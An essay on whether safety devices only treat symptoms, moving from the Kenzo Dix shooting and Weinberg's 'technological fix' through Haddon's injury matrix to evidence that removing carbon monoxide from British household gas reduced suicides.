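# Safety Devices and Root Causes: The Debate over Technical Fixes, from Firearms to AI

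## What is a technological fix, and why is it said to treat only symptoms?

A technological fix is an engineered solution meant to reduce a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or institutions. The term's inventor meant it as praise in 1965, but critics soon adopted it to argue that such fixes treat a symptom and leave the root cause in place. A root cause is a condition further back in the causal chain that keeps producing harm if one blocks only its later effects. Many of the disputed fixes are safety devices, which are features built into a product to prevent or limit harm from its use. Cars and guns have long had them, and AI developers now build safeguards into their models.

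The death of 15-year-old Kenzo Dix illustrates the disagreement. On May 29, 1994, a 14-year-old friend in Berkeley, California, wanted to show Kenzo a Beretta pistol that belonged to the friend's father. According to *California, April 26, 1995*, a case summary by Brady, the gun-violence-prevention group whose lawyers later represented the Dix family, the boy replaced the loaded magazine with an empty one, but a round was still in the chamber. He pulled the trigger and the bullet went through Kenzo's heart.

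One answer is to change the pistol. The family sued Beretta, arguing that the gun was defective because its loaded-chamber indicator, which shows whether a round is in the firing chamber, was a small red dot that rose only a millimeter. A court vacated the first verdict for Beretta because of juror misconduct, a second jury deadlocked, and a third cleared the company in August 2004, according to *Jury Clears Beretta* (2004), a notice from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. Brady nonetheless credits the suit with a California law that requires clear indicators and magazine disconnects, which stop a pistol from firing when its magazine is out. By Brady's own account, an empty magazine was in the gun, so it is doubtful that a disconnect would have saved Kenzo. A neighbor's recollection in The Christian Science Monitor, *Remembering Kenzo, and still trying to change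 gun law*, mentions only that the boy removed the magazine, and in that case a disconnect would have blocked the shot.

The other answer is to change how people own and keep guns. Overlawyered's *Berkeley gun lawsuit mistrial* (2003), a blog post scornful of the suit, emphasized the household's failings: the pistol was kept loaded in an unlocked camera bag, and the boy ignored his father's training and did not pull back the slide to check the chamber. CBS News reported that Kenzo's father, Griffin Dix, who had sued over the pistol's design, also joined the county district attorney's office in urging parents to ask, before a child visits another home, whether there is a gun there and whether it is locked and unloaded. One can go further back and ask why the house had a loaded pistol at all, in a country where, according to the same report, one in three homes has guns.

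### Weinberg's case for the fix

Alvin Weinberg, a reactor physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, generalized the idea of changing the product instead of the people and named it the "technological fix." In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) began by asking why social problems are so much harder than technical ones. He argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that is bad for society. Solving it means persuading all of them to behave differently, usually by giving up some gain or pleasure now for a later benefit that everyone shares. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

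It is also easier to tell when a technical problem has been solved than a social one. In an earlier and bolder version of the talk, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) said that a hydrogen bomb either goes off or doesn't, whereas nobody can say when a city needs no more renewal. He added that a neat solution often helps draw attention to the problem it solves, and he doubted that people would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available. He meant this as a point in technology's favor, but it can equally be read as an admission that engineers notice the problems their tools happen to fit.

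Weinberg used the term "social engineering" for attempts to change behavior through law, moral appeal, education or organization. A technological fix was a way around it. The fix would either eliminate the social problem without requiring anyone's attitudes to change, or alter the problem enough to make resolving it more feasible. The second promise is much weaker, since it doesn't claim that the fix will solve the problem. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the historian Sean Johnston describes how the idea shifted between a stopgap that gave social methods time to work and a large system that would make social science unnecessary.

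Weinberg's example of the intrauterine device shows how a technological fix is supposed to work. A woman on the contraceptive pill has to stay motivated every day, and a lapse can undo the month before, whereas with the device she has to agree only once. The device reduces the number of decisions that have to go right, but it still requires some motivation, and Weinberg granted that it met only part of the problem where men measured their manliness by the number of their children. In the earlier lecture, Weinberg reported that India was supplying five million of the devices a year and hoped to bring annual births down from 20 million to 13 million. Johnston points out that the fix also shifts power from the people who have the problem to the experts who solve it.

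Weinberg's most detailed example was water. A social engineer would tell Californians to use less of it, while a technologist would supply more by desalting seawater, which takes no water from weaker neighbors. Desalting a thousand gallons requires at least 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, or about half a cent's worth at the hoped-for price of 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A city such as Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water, which left about 19 cents to cover the plant, the pipes and the inefficiency of real machinery. Weinberg expected huge nuclear desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten or twenty years. The physics was sound enough, but his calculation didn't address who would build the plants or want them nearby. Johnston reports that the Johnson administration did not take up the grand version of the scheme.

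Weinberg's most provocative example was the hydrogen bomb. Religious teachers had tried for centuries to end war by making people good. Weinberg argued that the bomb instead relied on the fear of death, without changing human nature, and he considered weapons designers better than preachers at bringing peace.

Weinberg also proposed air conditioning as a response to riots. In August 1965 the police's harsh treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of riots in Watts, a neighborhood of Los Angeles. Johnston recounts that two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science assistant that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and that the government might use anti-poverty or housing money to air-condition slum dwellings. He told the chairman of the riot inquiry that this would cost $40 million for some 150,000 homes. No written reply from either man survives. Weinberg's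 stated aim was only to make riots less likely for long enough that "more profound social changes" could take hold, but he also claimed that cooling people down addressed one of the roots of the trouble, "personal discomfort". So even the fix that critics most like to mock was meant to address a root cause, and the dispute is over whether it was the right one. In the published essay he listed the idea among "really fanciful" fixes, next to Aldous Huxley's happiness pills, though he went on lobbying for air-conditioned public housing.

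The example nearest to guns came from Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner, who had said on television that he was interested in "remedies, not causes". Weinberg sent him a fan letter, which Johnston found. Weinberg's essay credits Nader with observing that a safer car is a quicker and probably surer way to reduce traffic deaths than a campaign to teach careful driving. On this view, if people insist on driving drunk, the answer is to build a car that prevents injuries even in a severe crash. This is passive protection, which works without any action by the user, as an airbag does. Devices differ in how much they require of the user. An airbag requires nothing and an intrauterine device requires one decision, but a loaded-chamber indicator is more like the pill, because somebody has to look at the indicator and understand it every time.

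### What he conceded, and what he kept

Weinberg conceded most of what his critics would later say. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them), and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His example was the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb. It was shaky in the short term because an aggressor still had a great advantage, and in the long term because permanent peace would require closing the gap between rich and poor nations. He proposed more technology to remedy both weaknesses, with civil defense for the first and cheap nuclear energy for the second. In a later speech he gave the green revolution in India as another example, because it had raised unemployment among farm workers and weakened the social structure of the village.

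Near the end of the essay, Weinberg listed the social engineers' objections to technological fixes. They said that fixes do not get to the heart of the problem, are temporary expedients at best, create new problems as they solve old ones, and require social action to put into effect. He conceded that "of course our social engineers are right". He wrote that technology would never replace social engineering, and that sooner or later a society needs something like the Supreme Court's decision on desegregation.

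The last of those charges deserves more attention than it gets. Nader's car is the standard success story. Wunsch (2021), in *Book Review*, a review of Johnston's later book on the subject, puts the American death rate per mile driven at 7% of its 1923 level and credits safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better roads. Wunsch adds that legislators had to mandate the belts and air bags, and that someone had to win over the public. California's pistol law is a similar case. An engineer can design a device without changing society, but getting it into every product usually takes political action.

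Weinberg still held that technology gives the social engineer more options, which makes intractable problems somewhat less so. He also held that it "will buy time", letting a society change by evolution where it might otherwise have had a violent revolution. He gave no example of a society putting such time to use, and people who are given a respite may relax instead. He had an institutional reason to be hopeful, which he stated openly. The government already owned great technical laboratories, including his own, and he wanted it to use them on social problems.

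### Shortcuts, symptoms and gun control

Weinberg defended technological fixes mainly for what they might make possible later, while the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended treating symptoms in itself. His 1968 article, quoted in Newberry's encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix*, uses the example of brighter street lighting. Critics said that lights do nothing about the motives for crime and merely move it to darker streets. Etzioni answered that nobody knew where the criminals went, and that the only known fact was a reduction in the original symptom. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it also means that nobody knows whether crime as a whole fell. His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that many social problems are so deep-seated, and people disagree so fiercely about how to transform society, that the choice is often between treating symptoms and "no treatment at all".

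The book that followed, *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (Etzioni and Remp, 1973), reviewed the evidence on four cases: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse (a drug that makes drinkers ill) for alcoholism, the breath analyzer for road safety, and gun control for crime. It defined a shortcut mostly as not needing very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning, or a revolution. The publisher's description uses the critics' own vocabulary, presenting the approach as one that deals with symptoms rather than root causes.

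Gun control differs from the other examples here, such as drugs and breath analyzers, because it is law, which in Weinberg's scheme is the first tool of the social engineer. A statute on who may own a pistol depends on police, courts and the compliance of owners, while a mechanism inside the pistol goes wherever the pistol goes. *Technologies of Violence*, a 2025 law-review article, makes the same distinction, limiting itself to "tangible instruments" for gun safety and leaving out law and norms. Etzioni and Remp could group gun control with drugs and devices only because they judged a measure by how much upheaval it requires, and a gun law requires far less than abolishing poverty.

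Critics can therefore accuse a law, as easily as a gadget, of treating only symptoms. Polsby (1999), in *The False Promise of Gun Control*, argued that gun laws may save some lives but divert attention from the roots of crime. A supporter of gun control, who sees the number of guns as the root, would say a better safety catch is the distraction.

In *The Truths We Must Face To Curb Youth Violence*, written after the 1999 school shooting in Jefferson County, Colorado, Etzioni (1999) agreed with conservatives that gun control would not solve youth violence and with liberals that better child-rearing would not either, but he called it a logical trap to reject each partial measure for that reason. By 2015 he had less patience with partial measures on guns. *University Professor Admits It* (2015), a hostile report in the conservative outlet The Blaze, describes him as dismissing small measures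 as inadequate and calling for "domestic disarmament", which would still be a change in law but hardly a shortcut.

### How a term of praise became a reproach

The idea of a technological fix is older than the term. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces it to Howard Scott, a self-taught engineer who led a movement for government by technicians after the First World War. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who rode on the outside platforms and were hurt when they fell off. Laws, policing and public education failed to stop people from riding there, so engineers built cars without platforms. Nader gave similar examples in a reply to Weinberg, including the stairway railing and the machine guard. In 1956 the chemist and planner Richard Meier had already written that social problems can often be solved by restating them as engineering problems.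 Weinberg supplied a catchier phrase and worked hard to spread it, and seven periodicals ran his essay within about a year.

Meier himself, by Johnston's account, attacked Weinberg's plan for giant nuclear-powered farming and industrial complexes. He argued that earlier schemes of that type had been "dismal failures" because their planners neglected customs, education, law and management. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted in 1975 that safer cars and polio vaccine were plainly sensible, since they served values people already held, but thought it naive to treat poverty the same way. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have harmful side effects, and go wrong more often, because they do address the root of the problem. This is a good reply, because a measure that reaches further back in the causal chain affects more of society, so more can go wrong.

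The philosopher Arne Naess argued that a fix looks reasonable because someone has first defined the problem narrowly, in a way that favors the status quo. Another philosopher, Alan Drengson, held that fixes are often short-term and incomplete, and so can hide the sources of the larger problem. Newberry reports a more specific worry, that relying on the hydrogen bomb weakens people's resolve to use diplomacy to settle the conflicts that lead to war. This is the opposite of Weinberg's claim that fixes gain time, and neither side in the early debate had much evidence.

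### The critic's argument, step by step

No one critic states the whole case in the form below, but the objections fit together into a single argument.

1. The harm has a root cause, some condition in how people live, own things or govern themselves that goes on producing it.
2. A safety device acts on a later link in the causal chain and leaves that condition as it was.
3. While the condition lasts, most of the harm continues. It continues in cases the device does not cover, through substitution (people reach the same harmful end by another means when the device blocks one), and through risk compensation (people take more risk because they feel protected).
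4. The device also causes displacement of reform, a fall in support for deeper change because the problem seems to have been dealt with.
5. Deeper change is achievable, and would prevent more harm than the device does.

Conclusion: society should put its effort into changing the underlying condition and should not rely on the device.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that devices are not enough, which Weinberg accepted in 1966. Someone could agree with all three and still fit a better indicator to every pistol while campaigning for locked storage, as Griffin Dix did. To reach the stated conclusion, the critic also needs premise 4, because a device that doesn't slow reform is worth having in the meantime. The critic needs premise 5 as well, because if the deeper change is never going to happen, no one will prevent any harm beyond what the device prevents.

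## How can one tell a symptom from a root cause?

Every harm has many causes, but the critic's first premise is that one of them is the root. Kenzo Dix died because a loaded pistol was in an unlocked bag, a round was left in the chamber, a friend didn't check for it, and the muzzle was pointing at Kenzo. If any one of these conditions had been absent, he would have lived. All of them were necessary, so necessity alone can't make one of them the root cause.

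Tracing the causal chain further back is not a reliable way to tell a symptom from a root cause. William Haddon, a physician who led the federal highway safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used polio as an example in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980). People once tried to keep children away from the virus, for instance by closing swimming pools. Haddon pointed out that vaccination acts later in the causal sequence. It works better because nobody has to keep changing their behavior.

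The remaining difference is that a root cause keeps producing harm. Calling something a root cause is therefore a prediction that it will continue to do so, and that prediction can be wrong.

### Haddon's matrix

In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson observed that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and Haddon reached much the same view three months later. In this view, energy causes an injury as a germ causes an infection, and a moving object such as a bullet is the "vehicle" that carries the energy. Prevention can therefore work at several points. In 1942 the researcher Hugh De Haven studied people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. His work showed that most of the people killed in car crashes would have lived if their cars had protected them better. In a 1970 account that the automotive-medicine association AAAM (2021) reprints, Haddon praised this research for trying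 to prevent the injury itself and not only the first step toward it. According to CDC, the federal public health agency, car safety standards that applied Haddon's approach saved an estimated 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

Haddon's matrix is a grid for listing the options. The rows are the periods before, during and after the event. The columns are the person, the object that carries the energy, and the physical and social surroundings. His example was a factory machine. A shield over the moving parts goes under "before" and "object", an automatic shutoff under "during" and "object", and a release that frees a trapped hand under "after" and "object". Better supervision goes under "before" and "surroundings".

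Children's gun deaths can be analysed this way because their circumstances repeat. *An epidemiological study of unintentional pediatric firearm fatalities in the USA, 2009-2018* found that 64.0% of the incidents happened at the victim's home, and that in 80.9% the gun belonged to a relative of the shooter. When the victim was between 10 and 14, a friend fired the shot in 32.3% of cases. The study also lists cases in which a child thought the gun was unloaded or had taken the magazine out. *Firearm injury and young children*, a 2025 review, describes a similar pattern among the youngest children, who find loaded, unlocked guns when adults leave them alone even briefly.

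For a child who finds a pistol, with the event running from the pull of the trigger to the bullet's impact, the matrix might look like this:

| | Person | Pistol | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Teach children to leave guns alone; teach owners to unload them | Loaded-chamber indicator; built-in lock | Locked storage, and laws that require it; no gun in the home; parents who ask about guns before a visit |
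| During | Keep the muzzle away from people | Magazine disconnect; personalized gun that won't fire for a child | Walls that stop a bullet before it reaches the next room |
| After | Know how to call for help and press on a wound | Almost nothing, since the bullet has gone | Fast ambulance; nearby trauma surgeons |

Lee, Laraque-Arena and Fleegler filled in a fuller version in 2024. According to a summary from Massachusetts General Hospital, where Fleegler works, they recommended regulation to bring smart guns to market, universal secure-storage laws, tight rules on selling military-style weapons, and training in calming confrontations.

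Haddon's matrix does not label any box as the root cause. The lawsuit against Beretta concerned the pistol column, while the bloggers who blamed the household were concerned with the columns on either side. Haddon judged every measure by how far it reduced the damage, whichever link in the causal chain it acted on. He added that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact causes, as a city does when it purifies water without knowing which germs are in it. He was impatient with people who assume that injuries call mainly for changing individuals, "whether the vehicle of injury is a bullet or an automobile". He thought this assumption led to blaming the victim, and that car makers had exploited it for years to avoid building safer cars.

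Haddon's ten general strategies against hazards went beyond safety devices, and the first was to avoid creating the hazard at all. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, suggest that this could mean not manufacturing certain types of handguns, and they liken his way of thinking to public health work on "root causes".

The matrix is limited, though, because it is built around a single event. It helps a planner find ways to stop a particular shooting, but it does not estimate how often the harm will recur in another form. It also does not explain why some groups of people are repeatedly among the injured, whatever the hazard.

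### Causes that find new routes

In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, the sociologists Link and Phelan (1995) examined why the health gap between rich and poor persisted despite better sanitation, vaccination and rising living standards. They started from the sociologist Charles Kadushin's 1964 argument that these improvements had removed most of the ways poverty made people ill, so lower-class Americans were no longer more likely to develop disease. The argument was plausible, but smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise replaced bad sanitation as the links between poverty and illness.

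Link and Phelan argue that social position brings money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections, which people can use for almost any purpose. In a cholera epidemic, these resources help a family leave town, and against heart disease, they help it find a good doctor. People with more of these resources are better able to avoid whatever danger they face. Link and Phelan call such a social condition a fundamental cause. It affects many diseases, works through many risk factors, involves access to resources, and remains associated with ill health because new mechanisms replace old ones.

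*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reviews tests of the theory's predictions. If people use their resources to avoid disease, the gap in death rates between those with more resources and those with fewer should be wider for diseases that people know how to prevent. An earlier study by Phelan and others had two physicians rate how preventable various causes of death were. It found significantly larger inequalities for preventable causes, such as lung cancer, than for less preventable ones, such as brain cancer. A gap should also appear when people learn how to prevent a disease. In 1954, as the evidence against cigarettes was emerging, education had no strong link with smoking. Over the next 45 years, better-educated people quit more and took up smoking less, so smoking became much less common among them than among the less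 educated.

The theory also includes conditions under which its prediction should fail. In a world with no new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments, each blocked route from poverty to disease would stay blocked, and the health gap between rich and poor would shrink with each one. Resources should also make little difference where nobody knows how to use them to protect health, or where protection reaches everyone regardless of means. The polio vaccine favored the well-off only briefly, because the government soon distributed it widely. Use of the Pap test for cervical cancer, which dates from the 1940s, still depends on a woman's resources. Phelan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the theory. Well-off people sometimes put status or beauty ahead of health, and if a researcher brings in such motives only after a prediction has failed, the theory becomes hard to refute.

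The theory of fundamental causes mainly explains why inequality in health comes back, and explains much less about the total amount of harm. When doctors learned to prevent and treat heart disease, lung cancer and colon cancer, overall death rates from these diseases fell while the gap between groups widened. A critic who cites fundamental causes to show that a safety device merely moves deaths around is therefore claiming more than the theory supports.

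Phelan and colleagues, who proposed the theory, favor devices that protect people whatever their resources or behavior. They recommend air bags over reliance on seat belts, and window guards in every high-rise apartment over advice to parents to watch their children. By the same reasoning, a costly smart gun that only careful, prosperous owners bought might reduce children's deaths while widening the gap between rich and poor children. Building the mechanism into every new pistol would spread the benefit more evenly, although poorer households might still end up with more of the old pistols.

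### Three candidates for the root of gun violence

People in the American gun debate disagree about which condition keeps producing the deaths. Some point to the shooter, others to the supply of guns, and others to poverty and inequality.

The sociologist James Wright, after some twenty years of research on guns, argued for looking at the shooter. His 1995 essay *Ten Essential Observations on Guns in America* put the number of guns in private hands at about 200 million and the number of violent or accidental misuses at no more than a couple of million a year. Even if each gun did harm only once and nobody ever sold another, the existing stock would be enough to sustain that rate of misuse for about a century. Criminals rarely buy from shops anyway. They get guns from friends, street dealers and thieves, and they want them badly because they live among other armed people and believe their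 survival depends on being armed. Wright summed this up as a law that "demand creates its own supply". If the government cut off domestic supply, he argued, the smugglers who bring in cocaine from Colombia could bring in handguns from Brazil.

This substitution argument has force when applied to determined criminals, but very little when applied to the shooting of Kenzo Dix. A 14-year-old showing off his father's pistol was not trying to acquire a weapon, and if the gun had failed to fire, he would have been very unlikely to look for a Brazilian one. The argument also doesn't fit suicide, which made up about half of American gun deaths when Wright was writing. The research organization RAND judged the evidence consistent with gun ownership raising the risk of suicide.

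Wright also attacked the idea that the mere presence of a gun incites violence, nicknamed the "trigger pulls the finger" hypothesis. He wrote that half of all households had guns, so if the hypothesis were true the bodies would be "piled three deep". His argument refutes only a crude version of the hypothesis. Suppose that a gun in the house doubled a risk of 10 killings per 100,000 people a year. The new risk would be 1 in 5,000, so almost every armed household would stay peaceful, but half of the killings in such homes would still be due to the gun.

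People who see the gun supply as the root cause argue that it is Wright's remedy, disarming dangerous people on the street, that treats the symptom, because in a country with so many guns, dangerous people will keep getting them. Other rich countries also have thieves, drunks and jealous husbands, but far fewer of their quarrels end in a shooting.

David Kopel, a gun-rights lawyer, objected in *The Ideology of Gun Ownership and Gun Control in the United States* (1995) to medical researchers who treat guns as "disease vectors". He wrote that the rural Midwest and older white men have the most guns and the least gun violence, so perhaps the cause is something else, "such as the collapse of family and community". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because places with many guns differ from inner cities in many other ways, and older white men have one of the country's highest rates of gun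 suicide.

Kopel's best illustration is Max von Pettenkofer, a professor of hygiene in Munich who drank a cup of cholera germs and came to no harm. Kopel argued that gun violence, like germs, needs a susceptible population and a suitable environment. But if a harm needs several conditions together, removing the easiest one is enough to prevent it. Cities got rid of cholera by cleaning the water, without first making everyone resistant to it.

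Advocates of the third candidate look for earlier causes. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children*, a 2025 study of child injuries in general, sets out a Haddon matrix and recommends policies such as tax incentives for low-income families because they would address "some of the root causes". On this view, a gun law and a police crackdown both look like treatments for symptoms. If, as Wright argued, criminals arm themselves because their surroundings are violent, one can still ask what made those surroundings violent, a question he largely did not address.

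Each of these accusations is fair on the accuser's own map of the causes, and there is always something further back.

### Do people kill people?

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is an attempt to stop this regress at the shooter. Wright put it philosophically when he wrote that guns "do not possess teleology", meaning that they have no purposes of their own. In his view, a gun is a piece of machined metal that sends a projectile at a target, and whether that is good or evil depends on the target chosen.

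The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the general principle in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). His value-neutrality thesis holds that technological artifacts neither have nor contain values. For Pitt, values guide the choices of beings that pursue goals, and a pistol has no goals. An artifact also results from many decisions by people who wanted different things, so it is hard to say whose values it would contain. Pitt discussed the famous example of the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built on Long Island to keep out buses carrying poor and Black passengers. He replied that what one finds in the bridges is building materials, and that any prejudice was in Moses. Hight and Norbisrath make a similar argument in *The social nature of technology fixes* (2021), where they say that cars once plainly improved human welfare and now do harm because of how, and how much,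 people use them.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour had rejected both the slogan and its opposite, "guns kill people", twenty years before Pitt's essay, in "On Technical Mediation" (1994). He argued that someone who is angry and wants only to hurt an enemy may come to want to kill once they are holding a gun. In his view, both the person and the gun are changed when the person holds it. He therefore attributed the action to the two in combination and argued that responsibility has to be shared between them.

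Latour's other example in that essay is a safety device, the speed bump. Many drivers ignore a sign asking them to slow down for pedestrians, but they slow down for a speed bump to protect their suspension. The engineers have replaced a moral appeal with a physical obstacle. A magazine disconnect does the same for one of the rules of gun handling, because it gives a boy who forgets to check the chamber some of the protection that checking would have given him.

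Pitt and Latour disagree less than it seems about what to do with a pistol. Pitt's thesis is about where values lie, and one can accept it entirely while believing that a different mechanism would have saved a life. The manufacturer would then be open to criticism for deciding to leave that mechanism out. They do disagree about blame. If responsibility belongs to the combination of person and gun, a murderer seems less responsible, which is what defenders of the slogan fear. Kopel compares gun control to the old English practice of punishing objects, under which people filled in a well after a man drowned in it. He considers this scapegoating, but filling in the well also prevented anyone else from drowning there.

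### Does the harm come back?

"Symptom" is more useful as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the harm returns by another route once the device is in place. Suppose the device blocks *B* deaths, but *R* other deaths then happen because those were blocked or because people relied on the device. The return rate is *r* = *R*/*B*, and the device prevents *B*(1 − *r*) deaths on balance. If a magazine disconnect blocked 100 deaths and led to 10 others, *r* would be 0.1 and the device would have prevented 90 on balance. If *r* is near 0, the device has dealt with those deaths as well as any deeper reform could have. If *r* is near 1, it has treated a symptom, and if *r* is above 1, it has led to more deaths than it blocked.

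Investigators have to track a fix's effects widely and over a long time. Hight and Norbisrath describe a copper smelter in Montana whose smoke was poisoning cattle with arsenic. In 1923 the company installed a device that cut the arsenic in the smoke to about a third of its previous level. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers in the South, but when the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic-laden dust remained on the site. In 1987 the government had to move the residents of a nearby community. Anyone who had measured only the smoke would have called the device a success. For Etzioni's street lights, the count would have to cover the whole city. Link and Phelan's work suggests also counting rich and poor separately, because a fall in the total can hide a widening gap between them.

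A gap in coverage is also different from a return, in which the harm comes back by a new route. If a child is killed with an old pistol that never had a disconnect, that is a gap in coverage, because the old route was never closed. The critic's third premise treats the two as the same, but poor coverage is a reason to fit the device to more guns, whereas a high return rate is a reason to try something else.

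Even with the same pistol and the same device, the rate will differ by kind of death. A child playing with a gun isn't trying to hurt anyone and has no reason to look for another means, so *r* should be close to zero unless parents who trust the device become careless about storage. Wright's argument implies a rate close to 1 for armed robbers. The rate for suicide is harder to predict because a person in despair intends the harm but may not try a second method. Only a count of deaths by every method can show how often that happens.

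## Do safety devices reduce harm when the cause is left alone?

The removal of carbon monoxide from British household gas was close to an experiment on this question. British homes used to cook and heat with gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In 1964, this gas was the means in 38% of suicides in England and Wales. From 1958 onward, the gas industry gradually removed the carbon monoxide or replaced coal gas with natural gas. The protection was entirely passive, because nobody had to install or remember anything, and it did nothing about people's reasons for wanting to die.

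### How many people turned to another method?

If everyone who would have used gas had found another means, the total number of suicides would have stayed the same. A minister told the UK Parliament that 5,492 people in England and Wales died by suicide in 1964, 2,089 of them by household gas. Provisional figures for 1974, given in a later parliamentary answer, were 3,891 suicides, 50 of them by household gas.

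| Suicides, England and Wales | 1964 | 1970 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household gas | 2,089 | 511 | 50 |
| All other methods | 3,403 | 3,429 | 3,841 |
| Total | 5,492 | 3,940 | 3,891 |

Between 1964 and 1974, gas deaths fell by 2,039 while deaths by all other methods rose by 438. If all 438 were people who would otherwise have used gas, other methods offset 21% of the fall in gas deaths. Between 1964 and 1970, gas deaths fell by 1,578 and other deaths rose by only 26, so the same calculation gives less than 2%.

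*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 62 studies of restrictions on poisons. Its before-and-after comparison for England and Wales shows suicides by other methods rising by 28%, compared with 13% in the parliamentary figures. Gas accounted for 43% of suicides in its data for 1962 and 1963, so the 28% rise implies a return rate of about 40%. The estimated return rate depends heavily on the years chosen, but it is not close to 100% in any of these comparisons.

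All of these rates assume that suicides by other methods would have stayed level if the gas had not changed, but there is some reason to think they would have risen anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that suicide fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to earlier British experience. From 1955 to 1980, suicide by means other than gas had a correlation of +0.88 with unemployment. If economic hardship was driving those deaths up, fewer of them were people switching from gas than the rates imply. This also suggests that one of the deeper causes of suicide was getting worse while total suicides fell.

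The psychiatrist Norman Kreitman had earlier looked for other explanations of the fall. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (1976), he found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. After considering a change in how deaths were classified and the trend in fatal accidents, he concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely, and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced this pattern. But suicides by other methods had increased markedly in some groups, and in certain groups the two trends seemed to offset each other.

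*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (2000), a reanalysis of the years 1950 to 1975, shows that among women and younger men, a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method declined, even though doctors prescribed dangerous sedatives and antidepressants to them more often than to younger men. So older men had another means available and mostly didn't use it. A single return rate for the whole country doesn't show this difference.

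People can also switch methods and survive. A 1973 article in New Society argued that suicidal people had moved to overdoses, which doctors could treat more easily, citing a rise in attempted suicide by self-poisoning. If that is right, the gas change prevented fewer attempts than the death counts suggest, but it still prevented deaths. If everyone switched to a method that killed half as often, the return rate would be 100% for attempts and 50% for deaths.

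### When gas arrived, and when it came back

*Suicide epidemics* tests the same reasoning in reverse, using data from England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, when gas was becoming a common method. Among men, the suicide rate by gassing rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while the rate by all other methods fell from 21.0 to 20.1. The overall male rate therefore rose from 22.1 to 28.6. If gas had only replaced other methods, the overall rate would have stayed the same. The Depression overlapped with these years, but if hardship had caused the rise, suicides by other methods should have risen too.

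Gassing then returned as a method of suicide, mostly through car exhaust. It accounted for 13,806 suicides in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, and the overall suicide rate among men rose again. The return was slow and came years after household gas had become safe, so a study that stopped in 1970 would have missed it. According to a table that Lim and colleagues compiled, exhaust suicides fell by 58% between 1992 and 1998, after catalytic converters became standard on new cars. Increases in suicide by other methods offset about 42% of that fall, and the overall rate fell by 8%.

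The British result looks less general when compared with other countries. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but the total suicide rate fell by only 0.9, a return rate of about 77% on the same crude assumption. In the Netherlands, West Germany, Belgium, Japan and Australia, the total rate rose after the gas changed. Substitution can't explain all of that rise. Before the Dutch change, 14 people per million died by gas each year, and afterward deaths by other methods rose by 34 per million. Even if all 14 had switched methods, 20 per million of the rise would remain unexplained.

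Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines to test whether people switch to other methods. If people always switched, a large fall in one method should go with an equally large rise in the others, and a line through the data should have a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14), and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental. The test is weaker than it looks because they fitted the line to predict the change in the restricted method from the change in the others, which varied more than twice as widely. A line fitted in that direction comes out much flatter than −1 even when everyone switches.

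Checking whether the same kinds of people are dying is a better way to detect switching than comparing total deaths. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, a 2026 study of South Korea, compared the years before and after the country banned the weedkiller paraquat and found that pesticide suicides fell from 23,183 to 11,779, while suicides by gas poisoning rose from 3,300 to 23,562. The jump in gas deaths began in August 2008, about three years before the restrictions, so the totals alone would give a misleading picture of large-scale switching. People aged 65 and over accounted for 55% of the pesticide deaths but only 7% of the gas deaths, which shows that most of those who died by gas were different people from those who had been dying by pesticide.

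The wider evidence is uneven in quality. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 reviews and rated 12 critically low, though they rated the review by Lim and colleagues moderate to high. They still found that pesticide bans reduced suicide rates and that barriers at places where people jump had strong effects. Some people do go to unprotected sites instead. In research cited by Lim and colleagues, barriers cut deaths by 86% at the protected sites and deaths at unprotected sites rose by 44%, but deaths by jumping fell by 28% overall.

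In England and Wales, then, the gas change prevented many suicides rather than just shifting them to other methods. Critics can still object that most of the harm continued, since 71% as many people died by suicide in 1974 as in 1964. This was mainly because the change affected only one method, and most people who died by suicide in 1964 had used others.

### Do drivers use up the safety of their cars?

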